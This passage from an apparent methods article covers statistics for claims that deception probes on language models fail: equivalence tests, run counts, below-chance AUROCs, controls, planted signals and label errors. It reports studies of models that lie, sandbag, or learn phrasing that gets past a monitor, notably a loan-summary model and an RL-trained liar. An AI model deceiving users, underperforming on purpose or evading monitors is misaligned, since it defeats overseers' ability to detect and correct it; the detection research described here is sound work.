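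Nadaf reports this and concludes that the experiment establishes "an absence, not a bounded absence". That conclusion is too strong, because without a bound the experiment shows only a non-significant difference, which leaves the result unresolved. The significance of a positive finding can also depend on the unit of analysis. A different intervention in the same paper had a p-value of 0.033 over items and 0.052 over prompts, although the estimated effect was larger over prompts.

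### Training runs as a second level

A study may use many prompts but test only one trained model or one trained probe. Retraining with a different random seed would change the results somewhat, and we can't estimate by how much from the prompts alone.

Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, separate the two sources of variation. The AUROC measured in one run is

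measured AUROC = μ + a + e

where μ is the training method's average AUROC, a is the deviation of this particular run, with variance σ², and e is the error from testing on a finite set of items, with average variance v. If each run has its own test items, the difference between two methods with n runs each has variance

2(σ² + v)/n

Adding test items reduces the item error, v, but not the variation between runs, σ². Only adding runs reduces the contribution of both to the overall error. Using the same items for every run removes some of the item error from the comparison, but not the variation between runs.

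They apply this to an earlier comparison of two ways to train an image model that must also recognise unfamiliar images. With two runs per method, the average AUROCs were 0.702 and 0.708. With a margin of ±0.01, TOST gave p = 0.33, and the 90% interval for the difference ran from −0.032 to 0.043. Item error made up about 14% of the variance, so even unlimited test images would have reduced the standard error by only about 7%.

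The number of runs needed for 80% power follows from the same 2.926 standard errors as the number of examples did. With the estimated variance per run of 0.0000634,

n ≥ 2 × 0.0000634 × 2.926²/0.01² ≈ 10.9

and a correction for small samples raises this to 12 runs per method. With the two runs actually used, the chance of certifying equivalence was about 3% even if the methods were identical. If the true difference equals the observed one, the requirement rises to about 42.

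The figure of 12 is very uncertain because it relies on a variance estimated from two runs per method. Knopov and Shvai calculate that the true requirement could be anywhere from 4 to several thousand. They recommend a pilot of four to six runs per method. But when they put the pilot's variance directly into the formula in a test on a public collection of 1,000 networks, the final experiment certified equivalence only 60% to 66% of the time instead of the intended 80%. Using an upper confidence limit for the variance raised the rate to 78–80% but required more runs. No single number of runs suits every task. Across 25 copies of the language model BERT, the standard deviation of accuracy was 0.002 on one task and 0.061 on another.

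The scope of a negative claim about a probe determines whether it requires several runs. "This probe does not track deception in this model" is about one fixed score, so new test scenarios are enough. "Linear probes trained this way do not track deception" requires several trained probes, and a claim about models fine-tuned in a certain way requires several models. Retraining a probe can change its performance substantially. When Yen trained the same kind of probe on 20 different splits of the data, the standard deviation of the AUROC was between 0.01 and 0.10, depending on the layer.

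An interval that ignores this variation can miss the true value much more often than it should. In simulations by Knopov and Shvai where runs varied by 0.01, 95% intervals based on resampling only the test items contained the true difference between methods about 53% of the time. Resampling runs as well raised this to 84% with two runs per method and about 95% with eight. A team with only one run can estimate the variation from similar models it trained several times, as Nadaf did for some comparisons.

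Averaging over runs can also hide a signal. If half of the probes from a recipe have an AUROC of 0.35 and the other half have 0.65, the average is 0.50 even though every probe carries information. A paper should report the AUROC of each run alongside the average.

### Why a useless probe can score below 0.5

So far, we have treated 0.5 as chance. That is correct on average for a fixed score unrelated to the labels, but it can be wrong for a probe trained and tested by cross-validation, where each example is held out of training in turn.

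Under leave-one-out cross-validation, a probe that ignores the activations can still get an AUROC far from 0.5. This happens if it gives each held-out text a score equal to the share of lies in the remaining texts. With ten lies and ten honest answers, holding out a lie leaves nine lies among 19 texts, so the lie scores 9/19 ≈ 0.47. Holding out an honest answer leaves ten lies among 19, so the honest answer scores 10/19 ≈ 0.53. Every lie scores below every honest answer, so the AUROC is exactly 0.

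Real probes show a milder version of this bias, because removing an example from a balanced set leaves more examples of the other class. When Fayyazi and colleagues shuffled the labels within each template and refitted their probes, the average AUROC was 0.46. In an equivalence test with a margin of 0.45 to 0.55, a useless probe would therefore score barely inside the margin and often fail. A weak signal that raised the AUROC by 0.04 would bring the score to 0.50, which looks like chance. The cleanest solution is to train on some scenarios and test on entirely different ones. If there is too little data for that, the team can centre its margin on the average from shuffled labels, but this is only approximate because the bias may change when the probe has a real signal to learn.

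Splitting related examples between training and test sets can push scores much lower. Yen trained probes on pairs of nearly identical prompts, one in which the supplied text contradicted the model's own knowledge and one in which it did not. A random split often put one prompt in the training set and its twin, with the opposite label, in the test set. Accuracy at one layer was 0.244, and keeping pairs together raised it to 0.56. If the twins had shared a label, the same mistake would have pushed accuracy up. In a less extreme case, leakage between opposite twins could pull a working probe down to 0.5 and produce a false null. (Confounded training labels can also cause below-chance scores.)

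### How well random directions score

Scores produced by chance also vary, and on some test sets they vary very widely. Yen gave a language model biographies that each contained one altered year and asked it to split them into separate claims and correct any errors. The model restored the true year in 108 claims and copied the false one in 62. A probe trained on a different dataset separated the two groups at the last layer with an AUROC of 0.98.

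Yen then scored the same claims with 1,000 random directions. The middle 95% of their AUROCs ran from 0.09 to 0.91. For scores unrelated to the labels, the formula for unequal classes predicts about 0.41 to 0.59. The observed range was much wider because a random direction picks up part of any difference between the two groups' activations, whatever the cause, so its scores are related to the labels.

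Let D be the distance between the two groups' average activations, and let S² be the variance within a group, summed over all entries of the vector. For a random direction w, the gap between the groups' average scores is normally distributed with a standard deviation proportional to D, and the spread of scores within a group is roughly proportional to S. The standardised difference d is therefore approximately normal with mean 0 and standard deviation D/S. Since AUROC = Φ(d/√2), a range of 0.09 to 0.91 implies that D/S is about 0.97. Collecting more examples of the same kind would not narrow this range, because D and S do not depend on the sample size. At this ratio, only about 15% of random directions would have an AUROC between 0.45 and 0.55.

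Two negative claims therefore need different comparisons. A team should compare a score's AUROC with 0.5 to show that the score doesn't rank lies above honest answers, and compare a direction with random ones to show that it has no *special* connection with lying. A feature with an AUROC of 0.80 on Yen's test would not stand out from random directions, but it would still rank the claims well. It might do so through some incidental difference between the groups, which could disappear on other data.

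The comparison also depends on how one draws the random directions. After correcting for the 21 layers tested, Yen's probe beat directions drawn uniformly (p = 0.02) and directions that followed the variation in the probe's training data (p = 0.01). It did not beat directions that followed the variation in the test claims themselves (p = 0.15). This last result can't show that the probe is no better than random, because an AUROC cannot exceed 1 and the random directions leave the probe very little room to score higher. A test set with more closely matched groups would give a fairer comparison.

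### Shuffled labels and random networks

Shuffling the labels shows what the entire procedure produces when the labels are unrelated to the signal. The researcher shuffles the labels, retrains the probe, repeats any choice of layer or settings, and records the AUROC. Many repetitions show the procedure's bias and spread under chance. Shuffling only the test labels, without retraining, would miss the below-chance bias and the advantage gained by picking the best of many layers.

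Fayyazi and colleagues shuffled labels only within each combination of model and template. Some templates led to far more violations than others, so a probe could score well by recognising the template. Shuffling within templates keeps those differences in the shuffled labels. They also calculated the AUROC only between examples from the same template. If every reply to a prompt has the same label, the researcher should shuffle labels between prompts, so that all replies to a prompt still share one label. With four prompts of each class, there are only 70 ways to assign the labels, however many replies each prompt has.

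With B shuffles, the smallest p-value the test can produce is 1/(B + 1). Yen used 100 shuffled-label probes, so after correction for 21 layers no p-value could fall below about 0.2. Even with more shuffles, failing to beat shuffled labels would not replace an equivalence test.

Another comparison runs the same analysis on a model with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 study that put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the researchers had deliberately left out any correction for testing thousands of regions. The 2025 paper tests a randomly weighted BERT model on 300 sentences from film reviews. Many components of the activations correlated with whether the review was positive, and a probe predicted this better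 than chance.

According to the paper, the correlations should disappear after correction for multiple tests, as the apparent brain activity did in the dead salmon study. Other effects are large compared with chance but no larger than those in a network with random weights. Such a network still maps different words to different vectors, so a probe can learn which vectors go with favourable reviews even though the network has learned nothing about sentiment.

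*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends several such comparisons, most of which need no retraining of the model. Each removes something different:

| Comparison | What it removes | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle labels within templates and refit | The link between activations and labels within a template | Bias from the procedure, choice of layer, differences between templates |
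| Draw random directions | What the probe learned | All differences between the groups' activations |
| Randomise all weights | What the model learned | The input text and the architecture |
| Reinitialise one block of layers | What that block learned | What the other layers learned |
| Rotate the activations at random | The meaning of individual neurons | Everything a linear probe can read |

The last row is a useful check on claims about single neurons, but it doesn't test a standard linear probe, because the probe's weights can be rotated to match, giving the same scores as before.

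If a probe does equally well on the trained model and on one with random weights, the result supports the claim that training did not make the property easier for that probe to detect. The probe may still track the property in the trained model, and may even be a good monitor, because the words of the text can be enough to predict the property.

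## Could the information be present although the probe misses it?

With enough independent test examples, a team can show that one probe ranks lies and honest answers no better than chance. A different probe on the same activations might still do well. Every choice of weights w has its own true AUROC, and a claim about linear probes in general concerns the highest of these:

AUROC(ŵ) ≤ max over w of AUROC(w)

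Here ŵ is the set of weights that training happened to produce. A held-out test estimates the left-hand side, so, as with mutual information, a low score puts no upper limit on what the best probe could do. More test examples don't change this, because they only make the estimate of ŵ's performance more precise.

### Too few training examples

In a simple case one can calculate how far a trained probe falls short. Suppose activations have d entries, each with independent normal noise of standard deviation 1, and the true average activations of lies and honest answers are a distance D apart. The best probe scores along the line between the two averages and has an AUROC of Φ(D/√2). A team has to estimate that line from n training examples per class. Its estimate contains the true difference plus noise with a total variance of 2d/n, so on new examples the standardised difference between the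 groups' scores falls from D to about

D² / √(D² + 2d/n)

For activations with 4,096 entries, this gives:

| Training examples per class | AUROC if the best probe has 0.92 | AUROC if the best probe has 0.76 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| 100 | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| 1,000 | 0.79 | 0.59 |
| 10,000 | 0.90 | 0.70 |

A team that trained a probe on 100 examples per class and tested it on 3,000 could pass an equivalence test with an AUROC margin of 0.45 to 0.55, even though a linear probe with an AUROC of 0.76 exists. Real activations have correlated and uneven noise, so the exact numbers will differ.

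The usual check is to plot a *learning curve*, which shows the probe's held-out score after training on 100 examples, then 200, then 400. If the score is still rising at the largest size, the probe needs more data. A flat curve is harder to interpret, as Carmichael (2026) found in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*. Carmichael trained linear probes to predict which tokens a language model would predict badly, then measured the rank correlation between probe score and prediction error, controlling for the model's output confidence. The correlation was above 0.2 for most models, and Carmichael treated anything up to 0.15 as too weak to distinguish from no signal.

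For the small model Qwen 2.5 0.5B, the correlation stayed between 0.145 and 0.153 as the training set grew from about 134,000 to 403,000 tokens. It then rose to 0.215 at 538,000 tokens and 0.248 at 896,000. Anyone who stopped at 403,000 would have seen a flat curve close to the floor. Retraining with new random seeds would not have revealed the later rise either, because results with the smallest training set varied by only about 0.005.

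The probes may also have needed more training steps. Carmichael's standard procedure makes 20 passes over the data, so if the sweep followed it, a probe with a quarter of the data also received a quarter of the weight updates. A team drawing a learning curve should train each probe until its loss stops falling, so that too little training isn't mistaken for too little data.

### The wrong layer or the wrong tokens

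A probe may read a layer that comes before the model has computed the property. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, gave Gemma-2-9B prompts with the lengths of two queues and a rule for setting a flag from them. A probe for the flag's value stayed at chance through layer 16 and rose to an AUROC of 1.000 in later layers. When the prompt stated the value, a probe could read it by layer 4. A team that tested only layer 16 could have run a valid equivalence test on the first task and still wrongly concluded that the model doesn't represent the flag's value. Testing every layer avoids this, as long as the team chooses the best layer on one set of examples and reports the score on another.

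Choosing which tokens to average matters just as much. Suppose lying shifts the score on 5 tokens of a 200-token reply by 0.8 standard deviations and leaves the other 195 unchanged. If the noise is independent between tokens, the average over those 5 tokens has an AUROC of 0.90. The average over the whole reply has an AUROC of 0.58 because it includes the noise from the other 195 tokens.

Changing the pooling rule can even move a score from one side of chance to the other. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) tested whether probes trained on simple examples, such as role-play, would detect deception in more realistic settings. A later experiment reused the paper's datasets on five smaller models, with probes trained on the role-play responses and tested on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately gives wrong answers to look less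 capable. With activations averaged over the whole response, the AUROCs ranged from 0.157 to 0.273, so deceptive responses tended to score below honest ones.

A follow-up on one of those models, Llama-3.2-3B, compared two pooling rules on 912 sandbagging examples. Averaging over the whole response gave an AUROC of 0.221, and averaging over only the last four tokens gave 0.577. When the experimenter replaced each response with a fixed one-sentence template containing the same selected answer, the whole-response AUROC rose to 0.428 and the last-four-token AUROC fell to 0.385. Each pooling rule needed its own probe, so the comparison changes both the probe and the tokens, and it doesn't show why the ranking reversed. Still, any report of a below-chance result for this model has to name the pooling rule.

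Probes trained on sandbagging examples reached 0.99 to 1.00 on held-out examples from the same dataset, so the activations contained information that distinguished the classes, though the probes may have relied partly on formatting. Averaging across tests made this harder to see. The mean AUROC across all 30 combinations of model, training set and different test set was 0.468, which looks like chance, but the average included strongly reversed results, with AUROCs far below 0.5.

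### Non-linear signals

A linear probe misses some patterns however much training data it has. Suppose a model has one feature for "this statement is false" and another for "the user asked for a false statement", and a reply counts as deceptive only when exactly one of them is on. If all four combinations are equally common, the average activation is the same for deceptive and non-deceptive replies. No weighted sum of the two features can separate the classes, but a small neural network with one hidden layer can.

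The natural check is to train a multilayer perceptron (MLP) on the same activations. However, a larger probe can succeed merely by memorising which label goes with each word. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), a study of how language models represent words and their inflections, controls for this by training a second copy of each probe on labels assigned at random to each word form. It subtracts the second copy's accuracy from the original probe's and compares linear and MLP probes only by the difference.

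In an equivalence test across ten models, Carmichael found that the average difference in correlation between an MLP and a linear probe fell within a margin of ±0.03, and called the two statistically equivalent. The MLP in that test used the same training settings as the linear probe. In a separate experiment, Carmichael tuned the MLP's size, learning rate and training time for each model, and it beat the linear probe every time. Among the seven models with a clear signal, the gains ranged from 0.024 to 0.067 and averaged 0.044. The 90% interval for that average is about 0.034 to 0.054, entirely above the ±0.03 margin.

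The equivalence test therefore supports a claim only about untuned MLPs, not non-linear probes in general. But on the models where the linear probe had nearly failed, even the best tuned MLP reached only 0.172, below the 0.21 that Carmichael required for a healthy signal. A team making a negative claim should tune its non-linear probe at least as much as it would if it wanted the probe to succeed.

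### A training set unlike the test set

A probe can learn a feature that works on its training examples but fails elsewhere, even when the same activations contain a better one. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, tested this on four sizes of Google's Gemma 3. Kumar instructed the models to answer factual questions either honestly or falsely and trained a probe on each model to tell the two apart. On ordinary text, every probe had an AUROC of at least 0.998. When the models answered in eight unusual styles, including pirate talk, Shakespearean English and sarcasm, the average AUROC on the largest model fell to 0.485.

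Kumar also trained probes on ordinary text plus four of the styles and tested them on the other four. The average AUROC was 0.983 on the largest model and 0.979 on the 4-billion-parameter one, so the probes had not simply memorised the styles they were trained on. Without this test, the earlier averages of 0.485 and 0.759, respectively, would have suggested that style had wiped out the signal and that the problem grew with scale. (The 0.485 covers all eight styles and the 0.983 only four, but no choice of four styles could account for the gap, because the other four would need an average near zero.) The contrast between honest and deceptive prompts came from instructions, so these probes may detect an instruction to lie but miss a lie that the model decides on by itself.

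Besides better training data, choosing better directions can also improve a probe. One way is to select among the principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, a language model read the texts that activated each component most and least, and judged whether the component looked like a general sign of deception. Probes restricted to the best-rated components closed 78% of the gap between an ordinary probe and an oracle on reports about insider trading, and 25% on sandbagging. The training labels contained enough information to do better, but the ordinary probe relied on features specific to the training texts.

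The result from a single training set is therefore weak evidence about a whole type of probe. According to *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, the instructions used to produce the honest and deceptive training examples explain about 70% of the variation in how well deception probes perform. To distinguish poor transfer from missing information, a team can also train a probe on some of the target examples and test it on the rest. If that probe works and the transferred one doesn't, the information is present and the original training set was the problem.

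### Perfect aliasing

Even a probe with plenty of data, the right layer and a perfect validation score can measure something other than what its name suggests. Jayabahu's main experiment shows how this can produce an AUROC close to zero on a model whose activations still encode the truth.

Each trial starts with a system prompt that states a secret bit, such as an access flag set to 1. A user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the bit. The user also supplies a code, such as K for 1 and L for 0, which changes from trial to trial so that no letter has a fixed meaning. Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for telling allies the truth and lying to rivals. By the end of training, it lied to rivals in every evaluated trial.

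| User | Secret bit | Answer the model should give |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |

A researcher who has no labelled lies might naturally train a probe for the secret bit on ally trials only. On those trials the bit and the prescribed answer are always the same, so a probe for the prescribed answer would be trained on identical activations and labels and would end up with identical weights. Jayabahu calls this *perfect aliasing*. The researcher cannot determine from any amount of ally data which of the two the probe tracks.

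On rival trials, the prescribed answer is 1 exactly when the bit is 0. If the probe detects the truth with an AUROC of a, scoring it against the prescribed answer swaps the positive and negative examples and gives an AUROC of 1 − a, whatever the model does. Jayabahu confirmed that the two AUROCs sum to one, to within rounding error, for 751 combinations of layer and model set-up, which checks the code but provides no evidence about the models.

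At the final layer, the ally-trained probe had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the secret bit on rival trials over three training runs. The same probe detected the prescribed answer with an AUROC of 0.994, although its low score for the secret bit could look like proof that the model had learned to hide the truth. Jayabahu also trained a new probe for the secret bit on ally and rival trials together, and it scored 1.000 on the same held-out activations in all three runs. Reversing the sign of the first probe would also have ranked the rival trials almost perfectly, but it would have ranked the ally trials backwards.

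We can't predict from the label argument which meaning a probe will take on. In all five set-ups where the trained model almost always lied to rivals, the ally-trained probe scored between 0.000 and 0.056 as a truth detector. In two others, where the model had learned to give every rival the same answer regardless of the bit, the probe scored 0.815 and 0.969.

Small changes in the prompt can have a similar effect. Jayabahu wrote 14 variants of an instruction telling Llama-3.1-8B to deceive rivals and trained a new probe for each, using only ally trials. On rival trials, the new probes' AUROCs ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, while a single probe trained once on a reference instruction scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on all 14 variants. The low scores therefore probably don't mean that some instructions reversed the representation of truth. For one variant, the new probe and the fixed one were both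 perfect on held-out ally trials, yet scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same rival trials. A comparison between prompts or models should include a fixed probe, because retrained probes can differ even when the activations have hardly changed.

The study has several limits:

- The probe trained on mixed trials had about 700 examples and the ally-only probe about 350. Jayabahu didn't compare them at equal size, so the result shows that a linear probe can recover the bit, but not how much of the improvement comes from separating the labels.
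- The prompt states the bit, so the successful probe may be reading a copy of the prompt. The queue task removes this shortcut, and probes still reached 1.000 there, but none of the models on that task lied reliably to rivals.
- There is one game with one-token answers, about 150 rival test trials per run, and no record of the exact class counts, so nobody can calculate proper intervals.
- Training on mixed trials requires labelled lies. A team monitoring a model that it has never caught lying doesn't have any.

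Jayabahu cites other reports of deception probes that score below chance, such as an average score of 0.376 after reinforcement learning, but doesn't claim that aliasing caused those scores. The experiment shows only that a below-chance score isn't enough to conclude that a model no longer encodes what is true.

### Can anyone show that every linear probe fails?

Testing probes one at a time can't rule out all of them, but a theorem seems to offer a shortcut. Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, studied how to erase a concept from a model's activations. They proved that no linear predictor can do better than a constant guess, under any convex loss, exactly when every class has the same average activation. (Convex losses include the ones that researchers normally use to train probes.)

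In one direction the proof uses Jensen's inequality. For a convex loss, replacing every activation in a class by the class average can't raise a linear predictor's expected loss. If all classes have the same average, the predictor then gives every example the same output, so it can't beat the best constant. In the other direction, start from the best constant guess under the usual logistic loss, with a share p of positive examples. The slope of the loss with respect to the weights is

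−p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀)

where μ₁ and μ₀ are the two class averages. If they differ at all, moving the weights a little way towards μ₁ − μ₀ lowers the loss, so some linear probe beats the constant.

This replaces infinitely many probes with a single condition, μ₁ = μ₀. But the condition concerns the true averages, and sample averages differ even when the true ones are identical. With the simple noise model used above, 4,096 entries, and 300 examples per class, the expected squared distance between the sample averages is then about 2 × 4,096/300 = 27.3. If a linear probe with an AUROC of 0.76 exists, the expected value rises only to 28.3, and random variation has a standard deviation of about 0.6. A measured value of 27.3 would therefore exclude only linear probes with an AUROC above about 0.76.

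To rule out every linear probe with an AUROC of 0.55 or more, with 80% power, a team would need about 15,000 examples per class, compared with 571 for one fixed score. The 15,000 figure is optimistic because it assumes the team knows that the noise is equal and independent in every direction. In real activations, a tiny difference between the class averages can support an excellent probe if it lies in a direction with very little noise. To find such directions, the team also has to estimate the noise. With fewer examples than dimensions, some direction will normally separate the training examples perfectly, whatever their labels.

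A narrower claim is much more feasible. If the team restricts itself in advance to probes on ten fixed directions, the same calculation gives about 1,100 examples per class.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) also points out that equal averages don't force every linear score to have an AUROC of 0.5. Suppose a score is 0 for every honest answer, 1 for 90% of lies and −9 for the other 10%. Both averages are 0, so the theorem applies, yet the score's AUROC is 0.90, and an alarm for scores above 0.5 would catch 90% of lies with no false alarms. This is possible because the theorem rules out an advantage in convex loss, which a monitor with a threshold doesn't need.

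Differences can also cancel between groups. He et al. used LEACE to remove information about chest tubes from numerical representations of X-rays. Tubes are much more common among patients with a collapsed lung. After the erasure, probes could still detect a tube when comparing patients with the same diagnosis. Similarly, lies about money and lies about test results could shift activations in opposite directions, leaving the overall averages equal. He et al. also warn that a linear probe fitted to the same data as the erasure must score exactly 0.5 on that data, because the erasure makes the averages there equal. This score is not guaranteed on new data.

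### What a probe merges

Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, argues more generally that absence is unprovable. A probe maps each internal state to a reading. If two inputs produce different readings, their internal states must differ, so the model distinguishes the inputs. If the readings are the same, the states may still differ, because a probe can map different states to the same reading. A probe can therefore establish that a distinction is absent only if it maps every state to a different reading.

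A linear probe's score w·h stays the same when h moves in any direction perpendicular to w. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, there are 4,095 independent directions of this kind, so a probe can miss information that is present in h. This is an objection only to the strongest kind of negative claim, that the model draws no distinction at all. It doesn't affect claims about whether a fixed alarm tracks the property.

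Mahran also proves that adding an observer helps only if it separates some pair of inputs that the existing observers all merge. So a hundred failed probes with nearly the same weights provide little more evidence than one. A few probes that differ in layer, pooling, training data and type cover far more of the ways the information could be present.

### Planting a signal

No search covers everything, so a team needs to show what its search would have found. It can do this with a positive control, by planting a signal of known strength and running the complete procedure on it.

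The team takes 1,200 honest answers and splits them at random into two halves, so any real difference between the halves is due to chance. It then chooses a random direction, measures the standard deviation of the pooled activations along it, and shifts every activation in one half by 0.74 standard deviations in that direction. Scores along this direction then separate the halves with an AUROC of 0.70, though the best probe may do better by cancelling noise. The team treats the shifted half as lies and repeats the real study with the same number of training examples, the same choice of layer and the same test.

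If the procedure reports chance on the planted data, then a chance result on real lies doesn't rule out a signal of that strength. With 100 training examples per class, the procedure would usually miss the planted signal, according to the earlier table. If the procedure finds the signal, the team should repeat the test with other random directions, since a single success could be luck. Finding it in 20 out of 20 attempts shows, with 95% confidence, that the procedure detects such signals at least 86% of the time.

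A planted signal tests only for the kind of failure it imitates. Shifting five tokens of each reply tests the pooling rule. Shifting half of the "lies" in one direction and half in the opposite direction gives the two classes equal averages, which a linear probe should miss and an MLP should find. Planting cannot expose perfect aliasing, because the team assigns the planted labels and knows exactly what they mean. To detect aliasing, the team needs test cases in which the competing labels differ.

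The planted effect should be about as large as the smallest one that would matter, since a method that finds an enormous signal may still miss a weak one. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) includes an effect of about the right size, though it compares model designs, not probes. It tested five ways of routing tokens to different parts of a language model and found all ten pairs equivalent in prediction loss, within ±0.03. A sixth design, which worked on a different principle, differed from the best of the five by 0.033, with a 90% interval of 0.025 to 0.041. The measurement could therefore detect a difference close to the margin, which makes the ten equivalence results more convincing.

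A control can also come from a real signal, ideally in a closely related model. Carmichael ran the same probing procedure on copies of Pythia 1.4B saved at different stages of training. The correlation was 0.314 after 1,000 steps and 0.106 at the end, and a search of every layer found nothing much stronger in the final model. The early result shows that the procedure can find a strong signal in a model of this size and design, so the low final score is probably not caused by a faulty probe. But 0.106 still exceeded all ten scores from probes trained on shuffled labels. The evidence therefore supports a large drop in the signal, which Carmichael calls a collapse, but not its disappearance.

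## What do wrong or ambiguous labels do to a negative result?

A team that plants a signal knows which examples carry it. For real lies, the labels come from a human reader, a judge (a language model that labels answers) or the instructions in a prompt, and some of these labels will be wrong. Random label errors pull the AUROC towards 0.5, so poor labelling can produce a negative result by itself.

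### How random errors shrink the AUROC

Let a be the share of answers labelled as lies that are really honest, and b the share of answers labelled honest that are really lies. Draw one answer from each labelled group. If the true AUROC is θ, there are four possibilities:

| "Lie" is really | "Honest answer" is really | Probability | Chance that the "lie" scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| a lie | honest | (1 − a)(1 − b) | θ |
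| honest | a lie | ab | 1 − θ |
| a lie | a lie | (1 − a)b | 0.5 |
| honest | honest | a(1 − b) | 0.5 |

Multiplying the last two columns and adding up the rows gives (1 − a − b)θ + (a + b)/2, which rearranges to

observed AUROC − 0.5 = (1 − a − b)(θ − 0.5)

If 20% of the labels in each class are wrong, the AUROC's distance from chance (0.5) shrinks to 60% of its true value, so a true AUROC of 0.70 appears as 0.62. If the error rates in the two classes add up to 100%, both labelled groups contain the same mixture and every signal has an AUROC of 0.5.

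The derivation assumes that labelling errors are unrelated to the signal. Honest answers mislabelled as lies must score like other honest answers, and lies mislabelled as honest must score like other lies.

The formula comes from *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues, 2015), which studies whether one can train on bad labels. It calls the AUROC "immune to corruption" because, as long as a + b is below 1, the probe with the highest AUROC on the noisy labels also has the highest on the true ones. This helps a team choose between probes, but it doesn't justify concluding that a probe's true AUROC is close to 0.5. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) derives the case of equal error rates for labels from judge models, and notes that collecting more data doesn't remove the bias.

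### Correcting an equivalence bound

To correct a confidence limit, divide its distance from 0.5 by 1 − a − b. With 20% errors in each class, an upper limit of 0.55 becomes

0.5 + 0.05/0.6 ≈ 0.583

The probe test with 600 examples per class had a 90% interval of 0.483 to 0.537, inside the margin of 0.45 to 0.55. If a fifth of the labels in each class were wrong, the corrected interval would be about 0.47 to 0.56, and the test would fail. The team could get the same result by keeping the original interval and narrowing the margin to 0.47 to 0.53. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) makes the same kind of adjustment when it tests a model's failure rate with an imperfect judge. With the narrower probe margin, the test needs 1,586 examples per class for 80% power, up from 571.

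The shares a and b are different from the judge's error rates, and confusing them can cause large errors when lies are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers are lies, and the judge mislabels 10% of the lies and 10% of the honest answers. It labels 45 lies and 95 honest answers as lies, so a is 68% (95 of 140), while b is under 1% (5 of 860). A probe with a true AUROC of 0.90 would then score about 0.63.

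A team can estimate a and b by checking some labels by hand. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, hand-labelled 120 responses and agreed with the judge on 85% of them about fabrication and 82% about omission. If the human is always right and the labelled classes are equally large, 18% disagreement means that a + b = 0.36, and an upper limit of 0.55 becomes 0.58. But with only 120 responses, the disagreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 26%, which puts the corrected limit between 0.57 and 0.61. A cautious team would use the higher figure. (Luikham chose responses to cover a range of deception scores, so the error rate on a random sample could differ.)

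*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses a human-labelled calibration set to correct estimates of a model's accuracy. Human labels contain errors too. According to *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), one can correct for these errors if their rates are known and if the human's and the judge's mistakes are independent given the true answer. They are not independent if a convincing lie fools both.

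### Errors that depend on the signal

The judge in Luikham's study made systematic mistakes. It sometimes reported an omission just because a response left out details that the user's question didn't require. If a probe were sensitive to the same feature of the text, the judge's errors would be related to the probe's score, and the correction formula would no longer apply.

Suppose half of all answers, true or false, contain hedges such as "as far as I know", and a probe responds only to hedging. A judge mistakes 40% of hedged honest answers for lies and 40% of unhedged lies for honest answers, and labels everything else correctly. The judge is right 80% of the time in each class, but 70% of the answers it labels as lies are hedged, compared with 30% of those it labels as honest. The probe therefore has an AUROC of 0.70 on these labels, even though it carries no information about lying. A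 cue that affects both the judge and the probe can also hide a reversed signal, one that scores lies lower than honest answers, by raising its AUROC to 0.5.

The opposite pattern is a greater threat to negative claims. One reason to probe activations is to catch lies that a reader of the text would miss, and a judge that reads only the text will label those lies honest. Take 100 obvious lies, 100 subtle lies and 200 honest answers. The judge catches every obvious lie and no subtle one. The probe ranks subtle lies above honest answers 90% of the time but scores obvious lies just like honest answers, so its true AUROC is 0.70. On the judge's labels, its AUROC is

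(200 × 0.5 + 100 × 0.1)/300 ≈ 0.37

The correction formula would change this to 0.30, even further from the truth.

Even a few label errors can hide a weak signal if they fall on certain examples. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) contrasts the modest average effect of random errors with a much larger worst case. If 5% of the labels in each class are wrong at random, a true AUROC of 0.60 appears as 0.59. If the errors instead fall on the highest-scoring lies and the lowest-scoring honest answers, it can appear as roughly 0.50.

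*Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan) proves that for a broad class of label errors that vary from example to example, a method that learns the best ranking from noisy labels also learns the best ranking for the true ones. This result applies to learning with enough data and doesn't provide a correction for the AUROC of a fixed probe. The practical remedy is to recheck labels without seeing the probe's score, focusing on answers labeled honest that scored high and answers labeled lies that scored low, and then weight the rechecked answers to represent the whole test set.

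### When nobody can say which label is right

All these corrections assume that a correct label exists and that someone could find it with enough effort. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers currently lack examples they can confidently label for strategic deception. They define this as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone in order to achieve something, so labeling an example requires knowing what the model believes and what it is trying to do.

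**Conditioned responses.** A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice may be closer to a stick insect, which misleads predators without intending anything, than to a poker player, who bluffs because of what an opponent will think. Smith and colleagues also discuss a model trained to summarise loan applications. Its rewards favoured certain nationalities, and a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe disfavoured applicants more critically, which got past the monitor. This could be a plan to conceal information or just a habit of phrasing. Changing what the audience knows and checking whether the model adapts would help distinguish the two.

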